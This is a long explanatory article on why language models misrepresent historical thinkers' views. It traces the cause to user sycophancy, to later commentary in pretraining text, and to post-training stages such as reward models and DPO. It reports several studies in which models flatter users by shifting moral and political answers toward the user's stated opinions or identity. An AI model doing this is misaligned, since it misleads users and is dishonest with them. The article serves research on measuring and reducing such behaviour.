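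A leading question contains a claim about the thinker. "Why did Mill want to abolish hanging?" contains a false one, since Mill defended hanging. A model that accepts this premise and also accepts the true one in "Why did Mill defend hanging?" is probably following the user's wording. If it accepts the false premise but disputes the true one, something other than the wording is biasing it toward abolition. A prompt can contain several cues at once, and *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tests contested terms, slanted premises and information about the user separately.

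A model can agree with a user's premise without flattering them. *BASIL* (2025) notes that changing an answer can be rational because a user's statement may contain valid evidence. If a model knows almost nothing about an obscure pamphleteer, a user's claim that he opposed hanging is a reason to think he did, but the user's own opposition to hanging is not. A user-stance experiment should therefore vary the user's opinions and hopes, and keep factual claims about the thinker out of the prompt.

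Projection and flattery are indistinguishable when the user already shares the model's default values. If an abolitionist asks for Mill's opinion and receives 0.7, either error would produce that answer, and repeating the question for the same user doesn't help. Chat logs have this problem whenever most users agree with the model. The Luther exchange has it too, because it contains no reply to a viewer who approved of what he wrote.

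### How far users move models

Sycophancy on moral and political questions can be very strong. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) gave three small open models a description of a user's beliefs, then had them choose between two positions on philosophy, politics or language research. The finished models sided with the user on about 92–94% of the items, where 50% would mean no tendency either way.

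Other tests show large differences between models. *SWAY* (2026) compares a model's agreement with a position when the prompt nudges it toward that position and when the prompt nudges it away. A score of zero means the direction of the nudge makes no difference. On moral judgments about everyday conflicts, Mistral averaged 0.52 and Claude Sonnet 0.13.

Sycophancy can also make an answer vaguer. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared the independent judgments of online posts by seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with their replies to the people who wrote the posts. The models shifted toward agreeing or taking no position when they addressed the writer. A simulated Kant who avoids the question may therefore be sparing the user's feelings or giving the even-handed answer that the model gives everyone.

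The closest published experiment to the one described above is in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026), which varied both the user and the model's role. It used 450 dilemmas about US policy, and a panel of three models scored each answer from −10 (left) to +10 (right). When given no role, Llama-3.3-70B gave answers to users with right-wing and left-wing opinions that differed by 10.3 points. The gap was 1.1 points for Qwen3-32B and −5.2 for Kimi-K2.5, which moved away from the user's opinion. Rescaling the scores to run from −1 to +1 gives c values of about 0.5, 0.06 and −0.26.

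Kimi's answers still depended on who was asking. When the prompt described the user's political identity but gave no opinion, Kimi's answers differed by 15.8 points between right-wing and left-wing identities, while Llama's differed by only 4.6. An experiment that varies only the user's stated opinion could therefore miss most of a model's sycophancy.

Fu and colleagues then had five of the models play a left-wing, centrist or right-wing American. The role explained about 11% to 25% of the variation in where the answers fell on the scale, but at most 1.3% of the variation in how far the user moved them. Interactions between the role and the information about the user were also small, at no more than 4.2%. This supports adding c·u as a separate term, because the user's influence seems to be about the same whichever role the model plays. The support is indirect, though, because the roles were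 present-day political types rather than historical figures.

A thinker's temperament may influence sycophancy more than their politics does. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) had 13 open models play 275 characters and respond to 4,950 user opinions. In many of the models, agreeable characters agreed with users more often. A model may portray Luther as quarrelsome, so its Luther could be less sycophantic than its Francis of Assisi. A researcher should estimate c for each thinker before assuming that one value fits them all.

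An older experiment used named politicians. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2024), in *GermanPartiesQA*, compared ChatGPT-3.5's answers to 418 policy statements with the official answers of German parties. They introduced either the user or the model as a party's parliamentary leader. One was Alice Weidel of the right-wing AfD:

| Prompt | Match with AfD | Match with CDU-CSU (conservative) |
|---|---|---|
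| No name | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| "I am" Weidel | 54.6% | 62.9% |
| "You are" Weidel | 55.9% | 63.8% |

The simulated Weidel agreed more with the conservatives than with her own party, the AfD, with which her agreement was 55.9%. That is a poor imitation, because answering "neutral" to every statement would have produced at least 50% agreement with any party under the scoring rules. Projection would explain the result, since the model leaned left when it wasn't given a politician's name, but so would weak knowledge of the AfD's programme.

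The model also gave similar answers whether it was addressing Weidel or playing her. It may have used her name as a cue to right-wing answers without distinguishing the user from the role. In a user-stance experiment, a model this weak might treat the user's opinion as part of the thinker's biography. ChatGPT-3.5 is far behind current models, but in 2026 Kunkel and colleagues compared "I am" and "You are" prompts on environmental questions and still found that both could shift the answers.

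### Whether the default is flattery too

One objection to the distinction is that default values are themselves flattery, aimed at the average rater instead of the user. During preference training, raters reward answers they like, and the model then gives similar answers to everyone. On this view, a model that portrays Luther as repentant is flattering those raters.

Some accounts of sycophancy are broad enough to include projection. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) quotes AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's 2021 description of sycophants as people who do "whatever it takes to make you short-term happy". *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) also counts hedging a correct claim as sycophancy when the aim is to avoid seeming dismissive of people who aren't in the conversation.

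Rater approval could be a source of both flattery and projection. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains that the learned reward reflects the raters' preferences. If the raters like hearing their own opinions, the reward will favour agreement with users. If they also dislike anti-Semitism, it may favour a Luther who apologises for his.

But raters' approval may explain less of the sycophancy than the objection assumes. Yang and colleagues tested their models at each stage of training. Before preference training, when the models had only learned to imitate example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. Other AI models had written many of the example answers, though, so raters who helped train those models may have influenced the examples indirectly.

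Part of the measured default may be sycophancy toward the person who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, six models answered more like Democrats than Republicans on 70–77% of the most partisan questions. That share fell to 14–43% when askers said they were conservative Republicans, but rose only to 85–93% when they said they were progressive Democrats. The models chose the Democratic answer 75% of the time when asked what an unidentified asker wanted to hear.

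Those results suggest that models treat an unidentified asker as someone on the left. But the models were already near the left end of the measure, which limited how far a progressive user could move them. Their statements about the asker also may not describe how they produced their answers. Presenting the asker as a student, a retiree or an ordinary American changed the results far less than presenting them as a conservative Republican, so the lean isn't just a response to academic researchers.

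When a model simulates a historical thinker, varying the user's stated position can separate projection from flattery. If a simulated Mill's shift toward abolition disappears when the user supports the death penalty, the model was probably accommodating a user it assumed was an abolitionist. If the shift remains, raters may still have caused it during training, but changing the user's position will not remove it.

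The difference between projection and flattery affects how each can be fixed. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) measures sycophancy in reward models, which score answers during training, by comparing their ratings of identical content when the user approves and disapproves of it. Penalising the gap between the two ratings during training can shrink it. But if a reward model rates an apologetic Luther higher whoever is asking, both ratings rise equally and there is no gap to penalise. Checking whether raters agree wouldn't reveal the problem either, because they may all share the preference.

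### What remains when a model stops flattering

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, reduced sycophancy by training a model to give the same answer when the user favoured a wrong option as it had given when the user offered no opinion. The method doesn't require anyone to decide which answer is right. Their sycophancy tests used multiple-choice questions with correct answers, so the method's effect on moral questions and simulated thinkers is unknown.

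Removing sycophancy from the simulated Mill would make him give everyone the answer he gives when the user has expressed no view. If that answer is 0.5, the scores of 0.7 and 0.3 would both become 0.5, and the average projection would not change. If that answer is 0.7, both scores would become 0.7, and the average distance from Mill's documented position would grow from 1 point to 1.2, even though c had fallen to 0.

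Projection would also be easier to see. Before training, a user who supports the death penalty got a Mill who scored 0.3, because flattery partly offset the pull toward abolition. After training, with the flattery gone, the same user would get a more abolitionist Mill and might notice that something was wrong. A researcher could also measure projection without balancing the users' opinions so carefully.

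The training could do harm if it also makes models less responsive to evidence. A user should be able to correct the simulated Mill by pasting Mill's 1868 speech into the conversation. Researchers should therefore test a model's response to quoted texts separately from its response to the user's opinions.

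## What pretraining contributes: later writing about earlier people

If a simulated Mill drifts toward abolition regardless of who is asking, post-training may be responsible, but the drift could also begin in pretraining. Developers train a base model without rating its answers, but its training text contains a great deal about Mill, most of it written by people who lived after him.

During pretraining, the text-prediction stage, developers adjust the weights to make this total as small as possible:

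loss = −Σ log p(wₜ | all the tokens before wₜ)

The pretraining loss adds one term for each token, so a word that Kant wrote in 1797 counts as much as a word in a student's summary of him from last year. Developers filter their sources and give some more weight than others, but the formula itself doesn't give primary texts more weight than later retellings. Developers also usually delete duplicate documents, which removes extra copies of the *Metaphysics of Morals* but keeps a thousand summaries of it, because each is worded differently.

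The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the training text. If the prompt could belong to either kind of document, the best prediction is therefore a mixture:

p(w | c) = π · p_own(w | c) + (1 − π) · p_later(w | c)

Here π is the share of the matching text that the thinker wrote. Suppose Kant excludes women from the vote whenever he writes about voting, but only 30% of later pages about his politics mention this. (These numbers are invented.) If π is 0.05, the probability that the model's answer includes the exclusion is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3, or about 34%. A question in modern English looks more like the start of a study guide than of a page by Kant, so π is probably small. Adding a paragraph of the 1797 text to the prompt might raise π to 0.6, which would raise the probability to 72%.

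Later writing can make a thinker look worse as well as better. Hostile biographies can portray him as a villain, and a model trained on them can produce a caricature. Good scholarship reports his views accurately but often goes on to criticise them, and a model that rewrites it in the first person may keep the criticism. The Luther avatar's remark that anti-Semitic views "were expressed" in his later writings sounds like a reference article about Luther, with an added apology.

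### The Miranda hypothesis

*The Miranda Hypothesis* (Thomas, 2026) argues that one very popular retelling can change how language models portray a person. Jacob Thomas, who builds historical personas out of language models, named the hypothesis after Lin-Manuel Miranda, the writer of *Hamilton* (2015), a musical about the first US Treasury secretary, Alexander Hamilton. In Thomas's example, a model presents Hamilton as a consistent moral opponent of slavery, partly because he belonged to the New York Manumission Society, which campaigned against it. The model's answer omits that historians dispute his record, that he handled transactions in enslaved people for relatives and clients, and that he depended politically on slaveholders.

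Thomas makes three linked claims:

1. A famous person's own writings sit in the training text beside a growing mass of adaptations, commentary, teaching material and social media posts.
2. A model that learns to predict this mixture doesn't automatically treat the primary evidence as more authoritative than the later interpretations.
3. The model can therefore produce a composite that blends several periods and matches the person at no moment of their life.

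His example of a composite is a simulated Abraham Lincoln, set in 1847. When he asked it when a president may go to war without Congress, the simulation defended decisive action in emergencies and appealed to the eventual preservation of the Union, although the Civil War was 14 years away. The real Lincoln was a congressman who attacked President Polk's war with Mexico. In a letter of February 1848, he argued that the Constitution gave Congress the power to make war so that no single ruler could drag the people into one.

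The hypothesis is untested. Thomas has designed an experiment on Lincoln at four dates but has reported no results, and he hasn't measured how much of any model's training text concerns the musical. He describes visitors to the Schuyler Mansion, the home of Hamilton's in-laws, who assumed that the family had only the three daughters in the show. The family had 15 children, eight of whom reached adulthood. But a musical could mislead museum visitors without having much effect on a model.

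At least two things besides Miranda's musical could explain why a model portrays Hamilton as an abolitionist. The model could have learned this from Ron Chernow's 2004 biography, which Miranda drew on and which already presented Hamilton as a committed opponent of slavery. Assistants also condemn slavery by default, so the model might have given the same answer if nobody had written the musical.

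Existing models might help separate the musical's influence from other explanations. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on Polish time-locked models, describes two families of English models with a new cutoff every year, one from 2011 to 2022 and the other from 1999 to 2024. A researcher could have each model complete sentences about Hamilton and slavery. If the musical matters, the completions should change in models with cutoffs after 2015. Completions about John Jay, who led the Manumission Society and owned slaves but has no hit musical, should change much less. Nobody appears to have tried this, and some of these models may be too small to have learned much about either man.

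### Prompting, fine-tuning and training on old books

If modern text is the problem, more period text might fix it. In May 2025, Underwood and colleagues compared three ways of giving a model period text: putting period passages in the prompt, fine-tuning a modern model on them, and training a small model from scratch on books published between 1880 and 1914. The model trained from scratch, GPT-1914, has 774 million weights.

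Their dating program produced a spread of estimated dates for each model. They compared each spread with that of genuine prose from 1905–1914 using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two spreads are identical.

| Method | Divergence from genuine prose |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one example in the prompt | 0.310 |
| GPT-4o, twenty examples in the prompt | 0.350 |
| GPT-1914 | 0.006 |
| GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned on about 2,000 passages | 0.002 |

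On this test, fine-tuning works as well as pretraining on old books. But the program probably relies on coarse features of style, so it might miss opinions from 2025 in a passage written in the style of 1910.

Underwood and colleagues chose 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently. One was an encyclopedia entry on Alsace, then part of Germany, and another covered beriberi, which doctors often blamed on a fungus. Descriptions of places outside Europe tended to make racial generalisations. The researchers wrote a question for each passage, fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on the pairs, and tested it only on questions it hadn't trained on. Experts judged 80% of the fine-tuned model's answers plausible for 1914, compared with 64% for GPT-4o and 48% for GPT-4o mini without the fine-tuning. Some answers from the models that were only prompted showed a later viewpoint by mentioning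 what "is not yet known" in 1914.

A second group of experts picked the genuine passage out of four 56% of the time. They chose the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time, GPT-4o's 10% and GPT-4o mini's 4%. Fine-tuning had clearly helped, but the experts still chose the genuine passage more often.

The study tentatively concludes that simulating historical perspectives reliably may require pretraining on period prose. The evidence is partly indirect, because the experts never judged GPT-1914's writing. GPT-1914 did well with the dating program and can't have absorbed later ideas from books it never trained on, but it was less coherent than the modern models. Recent models' small dating errors on *Chronologic* indicate that prompting has improved a great deal since the study. The experts also gave one verdict on facts, style and attitudes together, so the study doesn't show which method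 best preserves a moral view.

### Models without the later books

Time-locked models, whose training text stops at a set date, come close to a natural experiment. If later writing is what modernises Mill, a model whose training text stops soon after his death shouldn't modernise him. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth compare a modern model to a historian of the Munich Agreement of 1938, who cannot forget the war that followed. They argue that no prompt can fully remove this hindsight, and they trained the Ranke-4B family of models without it. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents Talkie-1930, the largest of the models compared here. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, and *TimeCapsule* (Grigorian and Yaghoobian, 2026) presents a much smaller model of the nineteenth century.

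| Model | Weights | Training text | Training for conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsule | 1.2 billion | 136,302 documents, 1800–1875, mostly British | None reported |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens of English, 1700–1913 | Answers made from the words of period passages |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946 | Only texts from before the cutoff |
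| Talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens of English up to the end of 1930 | Period manuals, then Claude as judge and conversation partner |

Later text is hard to keep out of the training data. A library catalogue may date a journal by its first issue, so a series that began in 1789 can bring in volumes from the late twentieth century. Luo and colleagues discovered this when an early version of their 1913 model generated text stating that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 had abolished segregation. An earlier version of Talkie could list Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal laws, and the released version learned some details of the Second World War and the United Nations.

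Luo and colleagues also questioned several of these models about 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025. Even with lenient scoring, none showed knowledge of more than 0.9% of the events after its cutoff. Such a low score suggests little leakage only if the model can recall events from before its cutoff, and TypewriterLM recalled at most about 20% of those, compared with 53% for Talkie. Modern values could also leak in, and Luo and colleagues warn that these would be harder to detect than a mention of 1964, because someone would have to draw out particular answers and judge them.

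### The moral views they voice

Grigorian and Yaghoobian give the most specific evidence of period values. They mapped how closely their model, TimeCapsule, associates 50 words about civilisation and empire. In TimeCapsule, "progress" is close to "dominion", "conquest" and "missionary", while in a modern model it is close to "improvement" and "invention". TimeCapsule's training text also contains about five masculine pronouns for every feminine one. Grigorian and Yaghoobian kept this imbalance on purpose because correcting it would falsify the record.

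However, a word association isn't a moral position, and the two models differ in design as well as in period. TimeCapsule can barely state a position. When prompted about a computer, it wrote about a right lung that was "enlarged and hypertrophied". Grigorian and Yaghoobian interpret this as a Victorian chain of associations, from calculation to life insurance statistics to disease. It could equally be incoherent output from a small model, and such a model can't answer questions like whether Mill supported hanging murderers.

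Talkie can hold a conversation, but the published evidence about its values is mostly anecdotal. Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts* compares it to an educated gentleman of the high imperial era who is "full of bad ideas". The historian Benjamin Breen, who tested Talkie before its release, reports in *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026) that its answer about the distant future referred to Heaven and "the end of all things terrestrial", where people today would tend to imagine technology or climate change. Levine and colleagues warn that Talkie can be offensive but report no test of its moral views.

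Göttlich and colleagues say Ranke-4B reproduces a period's normative judgments more reliably, but their article gives no results. *Time Machine Experiments* collected moral judgments from a time-locked model, but no known study has asked such a model to answer as Mill or Kant and checked its answers against what the philosopher wrote.

### What happens when a modern model helps

Developers need example conversations to turn a base model into one that can answer people's questions. Ordinary examples come from present-day people or models, so they could bring back the values that the training cutoff excluded.

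Levine and colleagues first took questions and answers for Talkie from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge Talkie's replies and trained Talkie toward the ones it preferred, which raised Talkie's average rating for following instructions from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained it on selected conversations between Talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that the judging inevitably makes Talkie's behaviour anachronistic. After the training, a smaller version of Talkie answered in lists, like a web article.

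So modern habits of presentation returned, but nobody has published the comparison that would show whether modern values returned with them. Luo and colleagues' figures cover only factual knowledge. By the lenient standard, the conversational Talkie recognised 0.9% of events after its cutoff, up from 0.3% for the base version, or roughly nine events instead of three. Its recall of events before the cutoff also rose, from 9% to 53%, so it probably just became better at answering questions.

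Luo and colleagues used a stricter method for TypewriterLM. A program rejected any training answer containing a word that wasn't in the period passage it came from, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this". Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 answers, and people checked them for modern knowledge. Luo and colleagues then trained the 1913 model to write questions, which produced 287,860 more pairs. In a comparison judged by GPT-4o mini, one version of TypewriterLM beat GPT-1900, a smaller time-locked model trained on answers by modern models, 46.5% of the time. The strict method therefore seems to reduce usefulness only a little, although TypewriterLM's greater size may have offset some of the loss.

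The rule controls vocabulary better than it controls opinion. A model can deny natural slavery using the words of a passage that defends it, especially if those words include "not". Modern models also chose which answers or pairs to keep, and a model judging quality may prefer the more agreeable ones. Neither effect has been measured.

Anyone can run a cleaner test with the models on talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* download page, which offers the base Talkie, a conversational version and a "modern twin" with the same design but trained on web text. A researcher could give all three an unfinished sentence, such as "Mr. Mill told the House that the hanging of murderers", and score many completions. A difference between the base Talkie and the twin would point to the training text, and a difference between the two Talkies would point to the conversational training. The first comparison is flawed because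 the scanned books are full of transcription errors, so Talkie learned less from them than it would have from clean text and could get Mill's view wrong because it learned too little about him.

### A period is not a person

A cutoff removes only what people wrote after it. Training data that ends in 1913 still includes more than a century of commentary on Kant and over two thousand years on Aristotle, so the model may reproduce a Victorian view of Aristotle instead of a present-day one. Mill, who died in 1873, is a much better match for TimeCapsule's cutoff of 1875, but TimeCapsule is the model least able to answer as him. An earlier cutoff also leaves less text to train on. An English collection ending in 1797 would be far smaller than Talkie's, and Kant wrote mostly in German.

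Even a collection of text that ends at exactly the right date contains many authors. When Breen asked 100 copies of Talkie what year it was, the median answer was around 1860. In one reply, Buchanan was president and Lincoln was expected to succeed him. Asked about themselves, most copies answered as men, surprisingly often in London, with occupations such as physician or journalist. SourceForge's *History LLMs* describes the Ranke-4B models as "aggregate witnesses" to the writing of their era. An aggregate of 1868 would include both Mill's speech against abolishing the death penalty and the speeches of the members who disagreed with him. Thomas makes the same point about Hamilton, since ending the text in 1789 keeps out the Broadway musical but doesn't identify which arguments were Hamilton's.

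Breen calls "Chat with Abraham Lincoln" a ruse even when it uses a period model. Talkie's voice draws more on the past than a modern chatbot's does, but no model can recover Lincoln's private reasoning about emancipation from his published words, so an answer about it would be historical fiction. *Chronologic* cites Poibeau (2026) for the broader concern that a model of texts may not be a model of their writers' minds. This matters a lot if the user wants to know what Lincoln would have decided in a case he never faced, and less if the user only wants his documented position.

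Time-locked models may be more useful for measuring projection than for avoiding it. They presumably have default values too, and these should differ from a modern assistant's far more than modern assistants' defaults differ from each other. Suppose a model time-locked to 1875 has a default of −0.7 on the death penalty, in favour of hanging, and that default has a weight of one half. Its Kant would score −0.85 and look nearly faithful, while its Bentham of 1831 would fall from +1 to 0.15. The modern model in the earlier example showed the opposite pattern, with Bentham at 0.9 and Kant at −0.1. The fixed point would have moved with the default, from 0.8 to −0.7, which random coding errors couldn't explain.

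## What post-training contributes: examples, ratings and a trained character

A modern base model playing Kant mixes his own words with what later writers said about him. Post-training then changes how likely the model is to continue in each of these voices. It has several stages, and any of them could move a simulated Kant away from the 1797 text.

None of the experiments described here tested how models portray historical figures. Most measured a model's own answers, on subjects ranging from immigration to mathematics, so applying their results to a model's portrayal of Kant is an inference.

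### One prompt, two answers

Suppose a user asks a model to answer as the Kant of 1797 and say whether the state should execute murderers. Here are two answers it might give, both invented:

- Faithful: "The murderer must die. Nothing else satisfies justice, and a court may not spare him because his life would be useful."
- Softened: "Murder is a grave wrong, and the state must answer it firmly. Yet we must also honour the offender's humanity, and thoughtful people differ on whether death is ever right."

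Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Few of these examples are likely to involve Kant. But the same weights produce every answer, so training on thousands of even-handed answers about diets, careers and immigration could also make the model more likely to soften Kant's views.

In preference training, a rater sees both answers and picks one. A rater who knows the *Metaphysics of Morals* and has instructions to reward accuracy would pick the faithful answer, but a rater judging what an assistant ought to say might pick the softened one. Suppose 70% of raters pick the softened answer.

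Developers then fit a reward model to a large number of such choices. It gives each answer a score, r, and the usual assumption is that the scores predict the raters' choices like this:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on how far A's score is above B's. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and it approaches 100% as A's lead grows. The reward model has to score the softened Kant about 0.85 higher than the faithful one to predict that 70% of raters will choose him. *Chronologic* used the same formula to rank its reference answers.

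The reward model receives the raters' choice without their reasons. The raters may have preferred the softened answer for its humane view, its mention of both sides or its gentle tone, and each reason would imply a different way to score a simulated Maistre. According to *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), reward models often rely on incidental features of the chosen answers more than the human raters did.

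In the last step, developers adjust the language model to produce answers with higher scores, while penalising it for moving too far from where it started. If this training fully succeeds, the result is:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that before this step the model gave the faithful answer 60% of the time and the softened one 40%. The softened answer's share rises to 61% with β = 1, to 78% with β = 0.5 and to more than 99.9% with β = 0.1. A modest majority among raters can therefore lead the model to give the preferred answer almost every time, although real training usually stops before reaching these figures. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly from the pairs of answers.

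### Training toward a written character

Some developers also write a document, often called a constitution, that describes how the model should behave. In a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, the model criticises and rewrites its own answers using written principles, and is then trained on the rewrites. A model also takes over some of the rating, choosing which of two answers better fits the principles.

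A judging model guided by a single document may choose more uniformly than a crowd of raters. If it picks the softened Kant 95% of the time instead of 70%, the gap in scores grows from 0.85 to 2.94. With β = 1, the softened answer then rises from 40% to 93%, rather than to 61%. But if the constitution calls for accurate portrayals of historical figures, the judging model would favour the faithful Kant just as strongly. The effect depends on the document's instructions about roles and how the judging model interprets them.

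No known study has measured how character training affects a model's simulations of historical thinkers. There is some reason to expect an effect, because training in one area can change a model's behaviour elsewhere. For example, models trained to write insecure code have also given harmful advice on unrelated subjects.

### A reward model has leanings of its own

A reward model usually starts out as a language model, so it has tendencies that didn't come from the raters. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. It describes a pair from one developer that were trained on the same ratings. When the two models scored one-word answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is, the Gemma-based model scored variations of "Love" highest, and the Llama-based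 one scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

When Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models, the difference between Llama and Gemma shrank as they added ratings. Mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and Qwen still differed from the other two. Two companies could therefore collect identical ratings of the two Kants and still get reward models that score a new Kant differently. This evidence mostly concerns one-word answers, though.

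Reward models can have a political lean as well. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) found that open reward models tended to score left-leaning statements above right-leaning ones. The lean was stronger in the larger models, but these also had different training data. The models scored political statements on their own, so the study didn't test whether a reward model would penalise a call for execution when the user has asked for Kant's view.

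### Three changes that can look like one

Post-training can change a model's values, reduce the variety of its answers, and teach it to present both sides in a conciliatory way. These changes can occur separately, and each would affect simulated thinkers differently.

| Change | Kant, asked many times | Kant compared with Bentham |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in values | Moves toward the model's preferred view | Both move toward that view |
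| Loss of variety | Gives nearly the same answer each time | Can move closer together or further apart |
| Balanced phrasing | Weighs both sides without deciding | Both end up near the middle |

### Where values enter

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on when values change. The researchers trained small Llama and Qwen base models with supervised fine-tuning and preference training, stopping regularly to ask them 550 questions on 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral.

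The example answers had a large and early effect. Training a Llama model on WildChat, a set of real users' conversations with a chatbot, raised the average probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 38 percentage points. Neutrality was close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. Training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written answers to tasks, raised neutrality by 1 point and support for immigration by 15. Each set's answers leaned in the same direction as the model trained on them, since 72.3% of the sampled WildChat answers were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca answers were supportive. Developers chose both sets to teach models to follow instructions, rather than to give them opinions.

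Preference training on two standard sets of ratings changed the models' stances less. Bhatia and colleagues call the effect minimal, which slightly understates it, since one method raised support on climate change by 27 points. For one of these sets, they also report that neutrality fell by 5 to 24 points in all nine combinations of three topics and three training methods. If ratings usually reduce neutrality, the softened Kant's even-handedness is more likely to come from example answers than from raters.

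The effect was small partly because the preferred and rejected answers in these sets mostly took similar stances and differed in style. If two answers written in Kant's voice both demand execution, choosing the more polite one teaches the model little about the death penalty. To test this, Bhatia and colleagues created 9,453 prompts, each with one supporting and one opposing answer. When they marked the supporting answers as preferred, DPO raised a Llama model's support for immigration by 53 points. Reinforcement learning with a separate reward model hardly changed it, probably because of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. So ratings can change a model's values, but only if the paired answers take different stances and the method allows a large enough change.

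Two other results point to the examples. Yang and colleagues found that most of the sycophancy they measured was present before preference training. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that most safety-relevant traits of Gemini models seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, but cautions that this may not hold for other models.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, studied what happens when training data contain two opposing opinions. They mixed the majority answers of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, in eleven proportions and trained three base models on each mixture. On questions covered in training, the models gave the more common opinion more often than it appeared in the data, though the effect was weaker when they reasoned before answering. If 70% of the training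 examples about Kant softened his views, a model might soften them more than 70% of the time.

Liu and colleagues then tried to remove the preferences they had created. A second round of example answers, split about evenly between the two groups, brought a model back to neutral whatever its starting point, but an even split of preference pairs left DPO-trained models close to where they had started. By analogy, a developer whose examples had taught a model to play a softened Kant might correct the portrayal more easily with new examples than with new ratings.

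Deleting the softened examples may not be enough. Liu and colleagues also found that models trained on another model's answers pick up its preferences, even when none of the answers are to opinion questions. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* reports that filtering out examples with an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly. Training an assistant on examples about cooking might therefore affect how it portrays Kant, though nobody has tested this.

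Post-training moves different models in different directions. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared several models before and after post-training on conflicts between a cultural norm and a person's own preference. After post-training, Llama favored the person's preference more often and Qwen did so slightly more often, but DeepSeek and Mistral moved toward the norm. Llama and Mistral could therefore project different values onto Luther when a user asks them to play him and answer questions about obedience.

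### Why less variety need not mean more agreement

Models usually give more similar answers after post-training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced this through 13 checkpoints, or saved versions, of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights. They had each checkpoint answer every prompt 16 times and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. This table shows how much of the base model's variety remained after each stage, averaged over 15 tasks:

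| Version of Olmo 3 | After example answers | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons first) | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | 62% | 39% | 34% |

The Think version lost its variety sooner than Instruct, probably because it learned from the answers of only two other models, while Instruct learned from a broader mix. Versions trained without example answers or DPO kept about 93% of their variety.

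Varied wording can hide this loss. On a creative writing task, the Think version's vocabulary became more varied while its stories became much more alike in meaning. Twenty answers from a simulated Kant could likewise make the same point in different words.

Raters probably contribute to the loss. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people prefer familiar text. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, and found that raters tended to consider an answer more helpful if a base model gave it a higher probability. In their account, a rater's score is the answer's real merit plus α times the logarithm of that probability. They estimate α at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model. For answers of equal merit, full optimisation then gives:

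new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Since γ is above 1, common answers become more common and rare ones rarer.

This sharpening can widen the gap between a model's portrayals of opposed thinkers. Suppose a base model playing Kant calls for execution in 60% of its answers and abolition in the rest, and the same model playing Bentham calls for abolition in 70%. On the scale from −1 to +1, they average −0.2 and 0.4. If γ is 3, Kant calls for execution 77% of the time and Bentham calls for abolition 93% of the time. Their averages become about −0.54 and 0.85, and the gap between them grows from 0.6 to 1.4. But if later writing had already modernised the base model's Kant, so that abolition was his more common answer, the sharpening would move him further from his documented position.

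Losing variety also matters less when simulating a single thinker than when simulating a population. *User Simulation via Language Models* (Kang, 2026) argues that many failures of simulated people come from asking an assistant to play them, because assistant training suppresses the variety that base models keep. A simulated survey needs that variety, but Kant had one documented position on executing murderers, so a model playing him is right to state it every time.

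The loss is more harmful when the right answer is uncertain, as with Kant and undercover police. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to choose between options that should have come up equally often, and more than 94% of the replies gave the same option. A model might therefore explain correctly that Kant's readers disagree about deception, and then have its Kant permit the undercover officer's deception every time. Some models' answers instead vary too much, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026).

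### How balanced phrasing makes opponents sound alike

Recent comparisons show that language models give more neutral answers after post-training. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) tests models' political stances using politicians' social media posts. The share of neutral responses rose from 3.1% to 22.1% for Gemma, from 0% to 11.4% for Llama and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen after post-training. The paper suggests that developers may have been aiming for political neutrality.

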